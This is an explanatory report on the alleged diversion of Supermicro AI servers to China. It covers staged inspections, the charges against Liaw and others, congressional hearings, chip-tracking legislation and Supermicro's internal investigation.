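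The officer may not have believed any of it. Liang's letter lists federal authorities among those deceived, but the Justice Department describes the staging only as "an attempt to pass" the inspection. BIS had already stopped the deliveries, and the arrests followed about three months later. An officer who suspected fraud would have had good reason to look at the boxes, listen to "Michael" and leave without revealing that suspicion.

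### What the checks left untested

What the defendants allegedly took the trouble to fake gives a fair idea of what they expected inspectors to look at.

| Check | What it tested | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| End-user papers and leases | Whether Company-1's documents described a plausible user with enough space | Whether the documents were true, and whether any server was in the space |
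| Late-2024 company audit | Whatever the "friendly" auditor chose or was able to see | The data centres that the auditor allegedly helped Company-1 to keep out of view |
| August 2025 company audit | The number and appearance of units in three warehouses, partly through Sun's pictures | Whether the units worked, and where Company-1's other servers were |
| December 2025 US inspection | Physical presence, probably serial numbers, and the answers of Company-1's supposed lawyer | Apparently, whether the stickers belonged to the machines and whether the machines worked |

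Checking serial-number stickers, like counting servers, examines only the outside of the machines, and a sticker can be moved from one server to another with a hair dryer. Real servers also carry identification inside. Nvidia's data centre GPUs have their own serial numbers, which software can read when the server is running, and the server's management electronics normally store a number for the whole machine. An inspector could detect a non-working replica by trying to switch it on, and could compare a working server's internal numbers with its sticker and the sales record.

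An inspector could check a warehouse of 2,107 servers by testing a small random sample, since switching on all of them would take an impractical amount of power. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is fake and the inspector tests *n* machines at random, the chance of missing every fake is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Testing seven machines gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one fake if half the stock is fake, and testing 44 gives the same assurance if a tenth is. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone, and if every unit on display was a dummy, testing any one of them would have been enough to find a fake.

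The calculation holds only if the inspector picks the machines. If the customer picks them, a few real servers could be enough to pass the test. A video has the same weakness because whoever films it decides what to show. Opening a server and looking for the eight GPU modules would be quicker than a power test, but a replica with convincing parts inside might still pass.

Even a perfect inspection would have established only where the servers were that day. Company-1 could have shown an officer 2,107 working servers and shipped them out the same afternoon. Detecting that would take repeated visits or a continuing signal from the hardware, which is why some people have proposed chips that report their own location. A server's location also does not show who is using it, since a customer in China can rent computing time on a server in Bangkok.

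## How the scheme was uncovered and charged, to March 2026

The US government had suspected Company-1 for at least four months when the BIS officer met "Michael" in December 2025. The relabelling with a hair dryer is the best-known evidence in the case, but it came too late to have started the investigation. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it did not explain what had prompted the investigation.

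### What prompted the inquiry

Prosecutors issued two press releases on 19 March 2026, one from Manhattan and one from Washington. The Washington release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, credits the investigation to the FBI, BIS and the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, a team of national security lawyers within the department. Neither release mentions a tip, informant or suspicious shipment, or identifies the agency that opened the case. Press coverage of the indictment and the early hearings has not supplied these details either.

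Any account of how the investigation began is therefore inference. The spot checks that Nvidia requested in late 2024 may have found something suspicious, a bank may have noticed Company-1's large payments, or somebody inside Company-1 or Supermicro may have talked. Any of these could explain why BIS asked for a hold on deliveries in August 2025, but no public evidence favors one over another.

Supermicro's part in the investigation is also unclear. On the day of the arrests, the company said it "has been cooperating fully" with the government, which suggests that it was in contact with investigators beforehand. Yet Liaw remained an executive and a director until that day, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Supermicro could have answered questions about Company-1 for months without knowing that its co-founder was a suspect,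 or it could have known and kept quiet at the investigators' request.

### The evidence behind the indictment

Prosecutors published stills from surveillance cameras at the warehouse that they say show Sun and Broker-1 preparing dummy servers. They did not disclose who ran the cameras. The simplest explanation is that the warehouse had an ordinary security system and that Company-1, the local police or the warehouse's owner handed over the recordings. Investigators might instead have arranged the filming before the inspection, which would mean that they expected the deception and that the inspection was partly a trap.

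Investigators may have had help from abroad. In the Manhattan release, the U.S. Department of Justice thanked its Office of International Affairs, which asks other governments for evidence and for the extradition of suspects. That help may have concerned the footage, or only the search for Chang.

The footage is strong evidence against Sun, who has since pleaded guilty, but weaker evidence against Liaw, who does not appear in the published images. A warehouse full of dummies suggests that the real servers were somewhere else. Prosecutors will need shipping records, messages or witnesses to prove that they were in China.

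Prosecutors say the defendants discussed Chinese delivery locations on encrypted messaging apps, but they did not explain in March how they obtained the conversations. Such encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but someone can still read them on an unlocked phone at either end or in an unprotected backup.

Prosecutors filed the indictment two days before the arrests, so the messages it quotes to and from Liaw cannot have come from phones that agents seized on 19 March. Liaw took part in every conversation that the press has quoted from the indictment, whether with the Company-1 executive, a broker or Sun, so a single phone or account of his could have supplied them all. Investigators could have obtained the messages through a border search of his phone or a court order requiring a technology company to hand over a backup. But the other participants could equally have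 supplied their own copies, and no public information establishes the source.

The source of the messages will matter at trial. If investigators searched Liaw's phone or account, his lawyers can ask the judge to exclude the messages as the product of an unlawful search. They would have little basis for that if a Company-1 executive or a broker volunteered the messages, because a person who sends a message takes the risk that the recipient will share it. The lawyers could instead attack the witness's motives, particularly if the witness had cooperated to avoid prosecution.

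The jury may also see Chang's messages in his absence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors can use one conspirator's messages against another if they were written to advance the conspiracy and the judge finds it more likely than not that the conspiracy existed and that both people belonged to it.

Supermicro's audit records would have included the holds on Company-1's orders, the leases, the auditors' reports and the pictures that Sun allegedly supplied. The photographs prosecutors published of dummy servers staged for the August 2025 audit may have come from the same files. Prosecutors can use such records to prove what Company-1 told Supermicro, but to convict Liaw they also need evidence that he knew it was false.

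Prosecutors were still collecting evidence when they brought the charges. Gerut reported that by June a federal grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro for documents about Liaw and the others named in the indictment. Courts do not let prosecutors use a grand jury mainly to prepare for trial on charges they have already filed, so the subpoena was an early sign that they were considering new charges or new defendants. They added both later in the year.

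The BIS officer from the Commerce inspection can testify in person about the servers on display and the answers "Michael" gave. This evidence has fewer technical difficulties than the messages because the defence can question the witness, a US official. BIS can also certify from its own files that it never issued a licence for the shipments. A jury would learn little about Liaw from either, and prosecutors have not placed him at the inspection.

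### The arrests and first pleas

Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Sealing keeps an indictment secret, usually so that suspects do not flee or destroy evidence before their arrest. The court unsealed it on 19 March, when agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Both men appeared in federal court there the same day. Some early coverage was confused about Sun's status. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) describes him as both in custody and at large. The Justice Department's account is clear that agents had arrested him.

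Chang was not in custody. If he is in Taiwan, the United States will have difficulty bringing him to trial, because it has no extradition treaty with Taiwan and Taiwanese law generally bars extraditing Taiwanese citizens. The two sides do have a 2002 agreement to help each other gather evidence.

Scannell reported that Liaw obtained bail on the day of his arrest, while Sun stayed in custody to await a detention hearing. Much of the difference is probably due to flight risk, which judges consider when deciding on bail. Liaw is a US citizen with a home in Fremont, near Supermicro's headquarters, while Sun is a citizen of Taiwan.

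The case, 26 Cr. 100 (ER), went to Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty before him on 1 April, as Rubenfeld reported in *Supermicro cofounder, consultant plead not guilty in US AI chip diversion case* (2026). Liaw was free on a $5 million bond, and Sun's lawyer was still negotiating bail terms with prosecutors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia*. Chang did not take part, so Bloomberg's later statement that he had pleaded not guilty appears to be a mistake. Ramos set the trial for 2 November but later changed the date.

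A $5 million bond, which is a promise to pay the court that amount if the defendant fails to appear, is modest for Liaw, who owned 2.6% of Supermicro, according to Gerut. Tom's Hardware reported that Supermicro's shares fell by about a third after the charges, erasing more than $6 billion in market value. Those figures imply that the company was still worth roughly $12 billion and Liaw's stake about $300 million.

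Liaw's stake also bears on motive. Jay Clayton, then the US Attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues" and did not accuse Liaw of taking bribes or secret commissions. Because a large shareholder gains when sales rise, prosecutors can argue a financial motive to the jury without any hidden payment. Liaw's lawyers can reply that he already had a fortune in Supermicro shares and that a smuggling scandal was likely to destroy much of it.

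### The three conspiracy counts

The three original defendants each faced the same three conspiracy charges. In each charge, the alleged crime is the agreement to break the law. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the agreement existed and that the defendant knowingly joined it, intending to help it succeed. They don't have to prove that he took part in every step or that the plan worked.

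| Count | What the conspirators allegedly agreed to do | Knowledge and intent required | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to violate ECRA | Export or reexport servers to China without a licence | Wilfulness: knowing that the conduct was unlawful | 20 years |
| Conspiracy to smuggle goods from the United States | Send servers out of the country contrary to US law | Knowing that the servers were leaving unlawfully | 5 years |
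| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Obstruct the government's export controls by deceit | Intending to obstruct them dishonestly | 5 years |

The smuggling and fraud counts also require an overt act, meaning that at least one conspirator did something to carry out the plan. Placing an order or faking a lease would be enough.

The ECRA count requires prosecutors to prove that Liaw acted "wilfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a person generally acts wilfully if he knows his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know which licensing rule he is breaking. The federal appeals court for New York has taken a similar approach to export cases. Prosecutors therefore need not show that Liaw had read the rules on total processing performance.

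His messages of January 2025 may help prosecutors show that he knew such shipments to China needed permission. Even if the messages leave the destination unclear, they show that he was following the US restrictions on AI chips closely, so he would have trouble convincing a jury that he didn't know. The broker's link to news of smuggling arrests in August 2025 is similar evidence for the period after that.

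The harder question is whether Liaw knew that the servers were going to China. If he knew that Company-1 was a reseller and helped hide this from Supermicro, but believed that the final buyers were in Malaysia or Singapore, he would have deceived his own company and perhaps broken other laws, but he would not have joined a conspiracy to send servers to China. The alleged messages about delivery locations in China would rule out that explanation if prosecutors can show that he wrote or read them.

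Prosecutors can also prove knowledge without a message that plainly states the destination. A jury may treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The worried message that a Company-1 executive sent Liaw in March 2025 could support that argument. Carelessness would not be enough, though, and a sales executive who failed to ask an obvious question may only have been careless.

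*The smuggling count.* The smuggling statute covers goods sent out of the United States, whereas ECRA also covers reexports, so a server that Supermicro assembled in Taiwan would fit the ECRA charge much better. This may be one reason prosecutors limited their figure of at least $510 million to servers assembled in the United States. Smuggling carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors charged only conspiracy to smuggle, which carries up to five under the general conspiracy law.

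To prove the fraud count, prosecutors do not have to show that the government lost money. Since *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court has read "defraud" in the statute behind this count to include obstructing a lawful government function by dishonest means. Here, that function is the Commerce Department's control of exports, including its inspections. Deceiving Supermicro's auditors would not by itself defraud the government, because they worked for a private company. But it could be a step in doing so, since the government relies on exporters to find out who their customers are and to declare where goods are going.

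The December inspection fits this charge most directly, because the alleged target of the deception was a US official. Sun's role in the inspection is well supported. To convict Liaw on the same count, prosecutors must show that he too agreed to deceive the authorities. They say the encrypted messages included discussions of how to do so.

The maximum terms add up to 30 years, but a judge would be unlikely to impose a sentence near that for overlapping conspiracies. Federal judges start with advisory guidelines, which have long set a range of 63 to 78 months for evading national security export controls if the defendant has no criminal record. The range rises for someone who led the scheme or obstructed justice, and can fall for someone who pleads guilty.

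### Why the trial is in Manhattan

The Constitution requires prosecutors to try a federal crime in a district where someone committed it. For a conspiracy, that usually includes any district where a member took a step to advance the plan. Prosecutors can therefore have several districts to choose from, though Northern California would seem the natural one here because Supermicro is in San Jose and Liaw lives nearby.

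The publicly reported connection to Manhattan is money that allegedly passed through financial institutions in the district. Dollar payments between an Asian buyer and an American seller often pass through the district because many foreign banks settle their dollar transactions through larger banks there. If Company-1 paid for the servers this way, a jury could treat each payment as a step in the conspiracy.

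Prosecutors need only show that venue is more likely than not to be proper, a lower standard than for guilt. The federal appeals court for New York also asks whether the defendant could have foreseen that part of the scheme would take place in the district. Liaw's lawyers could argue that he sold servers in California and had no idea which banks handled the money. That argument is reasonable, but weak for an executive with decades of experience in international sales. Winning it would also gain him little, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that the government may retry a defendant after a trial in the wrong place.

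The law allowed prosecutors to bring the case in Manhattan, and they may have chosen to because the office there has lawyers who specialise in this kind of case. The office assigned both its National Security and International Narcotics Unit and its Securities and Commodities Fraud Task Force. None of the March charges was for securities fraud, but the task force may have been included because it has experience with large companies and complicated payments, or because prosecutors were interested in what Supermicro told its shareholders.

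### Liaw's defence up to summer 2026

Liaw's lawyers had revealed little of his defence by the end of the summer. He had pleaded not guilty, which requires prosecutors to prove every element of the charges, and his lawyer did not respond when Gerut asked for comment in August. It is unclear whether he will deny writing the messages, dispute what they mean, or argue that he believed what Company-1 said about itself.

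At a hearing on 10 June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). The lawyer's only reported argument was that the company's response could produce material important to the defence. The judge postponed the trial to March 2027.

Prosecutors must give a defendant evidence that helps his case and documents material to preparing his defense. This duty generally covers only what the government has, so it applies to Supermicro's internal files once the company hands them over. Liaw's lawyers could seek their own subpoena, but a court would normally require them to specify fairly precisely which documents they wanted.

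Those files could help him answer the allegation that he and Chang undermined the company's checks. If they show that compliance staff released the holds after an honest review, or that other executives knew the same facts about Company-1 and approved the sales, his requests would look more like ordinary salesmanship. The files would do much less to explain messages naming delivery addresses in China. They could also harm him, for example if they contain warnings he ignored.

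Defence lawyers in a separate chip-smuggling case in Texas argue that President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China supports their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. Liaw's team had not publicly adopted this argument by then. Prosecutors in the Texas case answer that the 2025 shipments were unlicensed at the time, and the same answer would apply to Liaw.

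## The April 2026 hearing and the claim of the largest violation

On 16 April 2026, four weeks after agents arrested Liaw and Sun, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The committee can investigate and recommend but cannot itself send bills to the House floor. Its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, made the case his main example of chip smuggling. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), he described a $2.5 billion case that "would be the largest export control violation in U.S. history".

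Moolenaar argued that Chinese companies buy whatever American chipmaking machinery, chips and AI models they legally can and steal the rest. Huawei, the Chinese technology group, had said it would make 750,000 units of a new AI chip, which he estimated was less than a week of American production after adjusting for quality. He said companies facing such a shortage either rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia or smuggle chips. He asked Congress to pass legislation against both but did not name a bill.

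Moolenaar's "would be" leaves open the possibility that prosecutors won't prove their case. Some coverage omitted this qualification, including Ommcom News' *China Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Panel* (2026). It quoted only the words after "would be" and reported that he called the case the largest violation, which made an allegation sound like a finding. It also misnamed the defendant as "Wally Liu".

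Moolenaar was less careful about who used the hair dryer. In his prepared text, he named Liaw and then said that "he and his alleged conspirator" used one to remove serial-number labels. Prosecutors attribute the relabelling to Sun and Broker-1 and have not placed Liaw in the warehouse. The mistake is particularly unfair to Liaw because the case against him depends on what he knew about other people's actions. Nobody had pleaded guilty by then, so the whole episode was still an allegation.

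### Testing the claim

Moolenaar did not say how he measured size, although he mentioned the $2.5 billion in the same sentence. Seven weeks earlier, at a hearing on 24 February, another Michigan Republican, Bill Huizenga, had called the supply to Huawei of chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC "the worst violation of export controls in American history" (Huizenga 2026, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*).

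TSMC had made the chips for another customer, and in 2024 outside analysts found one inside a Huawei AI processor. Huizenga said Huawei had obtained enough components to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its most advanced AI chips. US officials had not announced any penalty when he spoke. TSMC has said it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

Three older or smaller cases are useful for comparison because the US government published figures when the companies pleaded guilty or settled. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to sending American goods to Iran. The American company Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million hard drives in 2020 and 2021 without the licence that BIS said it needed. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, settled in February 2026 over machines that went through its South Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest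 chipmaker.

| Case | Value of the goods | Penalty | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | Over $32 million in US goods sent to Iran | $892 million paid under the 2017 settlement, $1 billion more in 2018 | Guilty plea |
| Seagate | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | Settled with BIS in 2023 |
| Applied Materials | About $126 million | About $252 million | Settled with BIS in 2026 |
| TSMC and Huawei | No official figure | None by February 2026 | Under US investigation |
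| Liaw | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China | None by the April hearing | Alleged, with one later guilty plea |

Moolenaar's claim is strongest when violations are measured by the value of goods sold. Company-1's purchases were worth more than twice Seagate's sales to Huawei and far more than the goods in the other two settled cases. But the $2.5 billion covers every server Supermicro sold to Company-1, including any that stayed in Southeast Asia.

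Seagate's case is larger by the value of goods shown to have reached a forbidden buyer. Seagate sold its drives directly to Huawei and disputed only whether the rule covered them, so nobody had to trace the goods through a front company. Prosecutors in the Liaw case say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, which is less than half of Seagate's total. To exceed that total, they would have to show that about 44% of Company-1's purchases, by value, ended up there.

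They may manage that. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* describes Sun's plea as covering a scheme to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers. But the plea concerns a plan, which the conspirators may have carried out only in part. The December 2026 charges could also raise the total. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that they concern more than 1,000 Nvidia servers, though prosecutors may already have counted some of these.

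ZTE paid by far the largest penalty. It first agreed to pay $892 million, with a further $300 million suspended. Commerce then found that it had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and in 2018 made it pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. The Liaw defendants are individuals who face prison, which can't be directly compared with a fine. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, as it did with Applied Materials. At that rate, the maximum fine for $510 million worth of servers would be about $1 billion, well short of ZTE's total.

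Measured by computing power, Huizenga's case is much larger, if his figure is roughly right. Outside estimates put Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip at the time, at about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance of about 12,500, compared with 15,800 for an H100 or H200. The 1.5 million chips would therefore equal about 1.2 million H100s.

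Company-1's purchases equal 67,000 to 91,000 H100s on the same measure, depending on whether it bought only H200s or only B200s. The TSMC components would provide 13 to 18 times as much. Huawei still had to package them, find memory for them and write software, and it surely wasted some. But even if two-thirds of the potential chips never worked, the rest would provide more than four times the performance of everything Company-1 bought. The comparison understates the practical value of Nvidia's servers, though, because they arrive complete and run the software most AI developers already use.

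Moolenaar's claim is easier to defend if it is limited to prosecutions of individuals for smuggling AI chips. The Liaw case is by far the largest of these, and none of the four comparison cases belongs to that group.

### Other AI chip prosecutions

Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike and chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, gave the committee a list of recent cases in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026). He first describes the Liaw case by saying that Liaw allegedly diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, but a few pages later he says that the operation yielded about $2.5 billion in sales. The second description is closer to what prosecutors have alleged.

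| Prosecution | Announced | Size, as prosecutors described it |
|---|---|---|
| Florida front company | November 2025 | 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs; nearly $4 million received from China |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s; more than $50 million received from China |
| Liaw | March 2026 | At least $510 million to China in about three weeks, from $2.5 billion in sales |
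| San Gabriel Valley company owner, California | October 2026 | More than $300 million in servers |

The Gatekeeper total includes GPUs that the defendants only tried to export. The California figure comes from the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), which announced a three-count indictment. The announcement came more than five months after the hearing, so Moolenaar could not have considered the case, but it would not have changed his ranking.

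The Liaw case is easy to confuse with another one. On 25 March 2026, six days after the Liaw arrests, the Justice Department announced charges against three other people over an alleged plan to smuggle AI servers to China through Thailand. That case also involves Supermicro servers, and Bloomberg later identified Company-1 as a Bangkok company. But the prosecutions are separate, and the $2.5 billion figure does not include the Thailand case.

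The cases grew quickly. In November 2025 prosecutors charged people over 400 older GPUs, and four months later they described three weeks of server shipments that would have held roughly 8,000 to 14,000 newer ones. This may reflect investigators finding bigger networks more than smugglers expanding. The A100 shipments and the sales to Company-1 overlapped, and a large, well-documented purchase through an official supplier probably takes longer to investigate than a small front company in Florida.

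Nobody can say with confidence whether the arrests closed a main smuggling route or a minor one, because estimates of how many chips reached China vary widely. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. By that estimate, even the largest prosecution covers only a small part of the smuggling, since everything Company-1 bought would account for about 9% to 15% of the total, and the $510 million worth for 2% to 3%. Moolenaar mentioned estimates from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, and at the bottom of that range Company-1 alone could account for most of the smuggling.

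### Did companies fail, or did enforcement succeed?

The day after the Justice Department announced the charges, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours strict controls on China, published *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) by the analyst Jack Burnham. It calls the case "a clear failure of industry self-policing" and a major success for federal law enforcement. Burnham wanted Congress to require more checking by exporters, to limit Chinese companies' access to American chips wherever they operate, and to give BIS more money.

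The brief gets some details wrong. It values the servers shipped in April and May 2025 at $150 million, while prosecutors say they were worth at least $510 million, and it places the dummy servers in American warehouses. Neither mistake affects its main criticism of companies. A manufacturer that checks its own customers will always employ some people who lose money when a customer fails the check, and Liaw and Chang allegedly had the influence to interfere with the checks.

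Burnham's proposed remedies fit the case less well. He describes a loophole that lets Chinese companies operating in the United States buy chips freely, but Company-1 bought its servers from Southeast Asia, and nobody has publicly accused it of being Chinese-owned. More mandatory checks might also have led to more false leases, unless people outside the sales chain carried out the checks.

Moolenaar credited the Trump administration with breaking up several smuggling rings in a year. Alperovitch was more critical, telling the committee that analysts and the Commerce Department had already flagged the route through Southeast Asia and that it kept operating "because of failures in enforcement". Huizenga had made a similar complaint in February about the TSMC case, which he said the government learned of only because of a technology blog. He also blamed Congress for the shortage of staff and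 money. The administration had asked for a 77% increase in BIS's budget and the House had agreed, but the Senate accepted only 23%.

The dates support Alperovitch's point about prevention. BIS did not ask for a hold on deliveries until about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China. Enforcement did not recover those servers, but it probably prevented later sales, and long prison sentences might deter other sales executives.

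Alperovitch proposed using civil penalties more often. BIS needs less proof than a criminal prosecutor to fine a company or take away its export privileges, and it can generally do so without showing that anyone intended to break the law. The threat of these penalties would give a manufacturer's other executives a reason to side with the compliance staff when a founder wants an order released. Civil penalties would also punish companies whose own employees deceived them, but BIS could reduce fines for companies that investigate and report promptly, as its settlement policy already allows.

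The Senate has also unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a programme at BIS to reward whistleblowers, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a May announcement from Senator Warner's office. This case had many potential whistleblowers, including the workers allegedly brought in for the August 2025 audit and the Company-1 executive who had told Liaw he was worried. Some were presumably paid to keep quiet or didn't know what the boxes were for, but the reward would only have to be large enough to persuade one of them.

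Other speakers at the hearing doubted how much could be achieved through better enforcement. Kyle Chan, a researcher who studies Chinese industrial policy, said that export controls had "bought us some time" but were no cure-all. Representative André Carson, a Democrat, argued that the United States was more likely to hurt itself through immigration restrictions and cuts to research funding. Neither disputed that smuggling was a problem.

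### Would location checks have caught it?

Alperovitch called chip location technology the most promising tool that would be available soon. He said it would give investigators leads but could not switch a chip off. He also said he had proposed a version that needs no GPS receiver in the chip.

One common design measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A computer at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key, which stops another device from replying in its place, and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds would show that a GPU was within 500 kilometres of a computer in Bangkok. A GPU in Shanghai, nearly 2,900 kilometres away, would need at least about 29 milliseconds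 to reply.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a poor connection can delay a reply even from a nearby GPU. A GPU that is switched off or disconnected from the internet doesn't reply at all. This is an important limitation in a case like Company-1's, because the lack of a reply wouldn't distinguish dummy servers, which could never reply, from an honest buyer's real servers that were still in their boxes.

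Location checks would still have made the deception harder. BIS or Nvidia could have listed every GPU sold to Company-1 that had never reported from Southeast Asia, and by the summer of 2025 that list would have been very long. Moving stickers would not have shortened it. Company-1 would have had to either explain why thousands of GPUs had not reported from there or switch some on in front of an inspector.

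In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the chip-tracking requirements before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in tracking being seen as feasible, and he said Nvidia never put that assurance in writing.

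Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Three days later, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China. The company had previously dismissed such reports as "tall tales", according to FDD.

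### The Chip Security Act

Foster and the industry were arguing about the Chip Security Act, a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have gone to a forbidden destination. As of 8 December 2026, it was not law.

LegiPlex's legislative tracking page *Chip Security Act* dates the Senate version to 8 May 2025. Huizenga introduced the House version a week later, ten months before the Liaw indictment, so the case did not inspire the bill, though it did help it advance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the arrests, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the effort new urgency.

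The committee's approval only sent the bill to the full House, and both the House and the Senate still had to vote on it. Some accounts treat the approval as passage, probably in part because the Senate passed the whistleblower bill in May and the two bills have similar names and purposes. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, another tracking page, gives the committee's vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. Committees sometimes hold both on the same bill, which may explain the difference.

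Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment to the House's bill that would start with an assessment of possible tracking methods and of incentives for companies to adopt them (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security*, 2026). By mid-July, the act was expected to join the Senate's version along with two other bills (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

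Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had not publicly taken a side until 3 December, when he endorsed the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that his was the last approval needed to add them to the defence bill. Congressional leaders agreed to this without a vote. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, and both chambers still had to pass it before the president could sign it.

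The version of the Chip Security Act that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March might not have stopped a scheme like the one alleged here. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a customer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, and that nuclear inspections are unannounced for this reason. Prosecutors say Company-1 was ready for both inspections in 2025.

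The same version also requires the method to allow "reliable verification", which would give Commerce grounds to insist on surprise visits or electronic checks. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

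## Supermicro's response and the case in Taiwan, March to September 2026

Supermicro says its own people deceived it. The company is not a defendant, and prosecutors had not publicly accused it of a crime by December 2026. But it took in about $2.5 billion from Company-1, and one of the men accused of arranging those sales co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board. US law can hold a company responsible for what its executives do, so Supermicro could still be held liable.

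### The first three weeks

On the day of the arrests, Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave and cut its ties with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, which left Supermicro with eight directors. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, the securities filing that reported his departure also announced that the company had promoted Deanna Luna from within to acting chief compliance officer.

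The share price fell by $10.26, or 33%, according to BLB&G (2026), a law firm that is suing Supermicro on behalf of shareholders. Lost business from Company-1 explains very little of the drop, since Company-1 had provided about 5% of revenue and shipments to it had stopped seven months earlier. Investors were more likely worried about fines, or about Nvidia giving its scarce GPUs to other server makers.

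Supermicro's CEO gave the fullest statement of the company's defence a week after the arrests, in *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026). He wrote that Supermicro appeared to be "a victim of the elaborate schemes", that it had taken action against "all identified employees", and that the affair had no impact on its business operations. He gave these assurances before the directors had announced their investigation, which led the company to dismiss more people.

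Scott Angel, the lead independent director and a former Deloitte audit partner, ran the investigation announced on 7 April with Tally Liu, who chairs the board's audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consultancy AlixPartners for the forensic accounting. Supermicro said the two would report to the other four independent directors. This excluded Liang, the chief executive, and his wife and co-founder, Sara Liu, which was sensible because the investigators had to find out what Liang knew.

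### What the directors found

On 20 August, Supermicro (2026) said in a summary of a few paragraphs that the investigators had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme. It said they had also found no reason to doubt the company's past financial statements.

The word "current" excludes Liaw, whom the summary did not name, and Cenly Chen, who was chief growth officer until April 2026. Shareholders have since made allegations about Chen.

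Another finding was that Supermicro had not "directly sold" controlled products to known restricted parties or locations. Prosecutors do not allege that it did. They say the direct buyer was Company-1, so the finding could be correct even if every allegation in the indictment is true.

The investigators looked at sales to Company-1 and to "a selection of other customers" who had bought restricted products. The summary does not give the number of other customers or explain how the investigators chose them.

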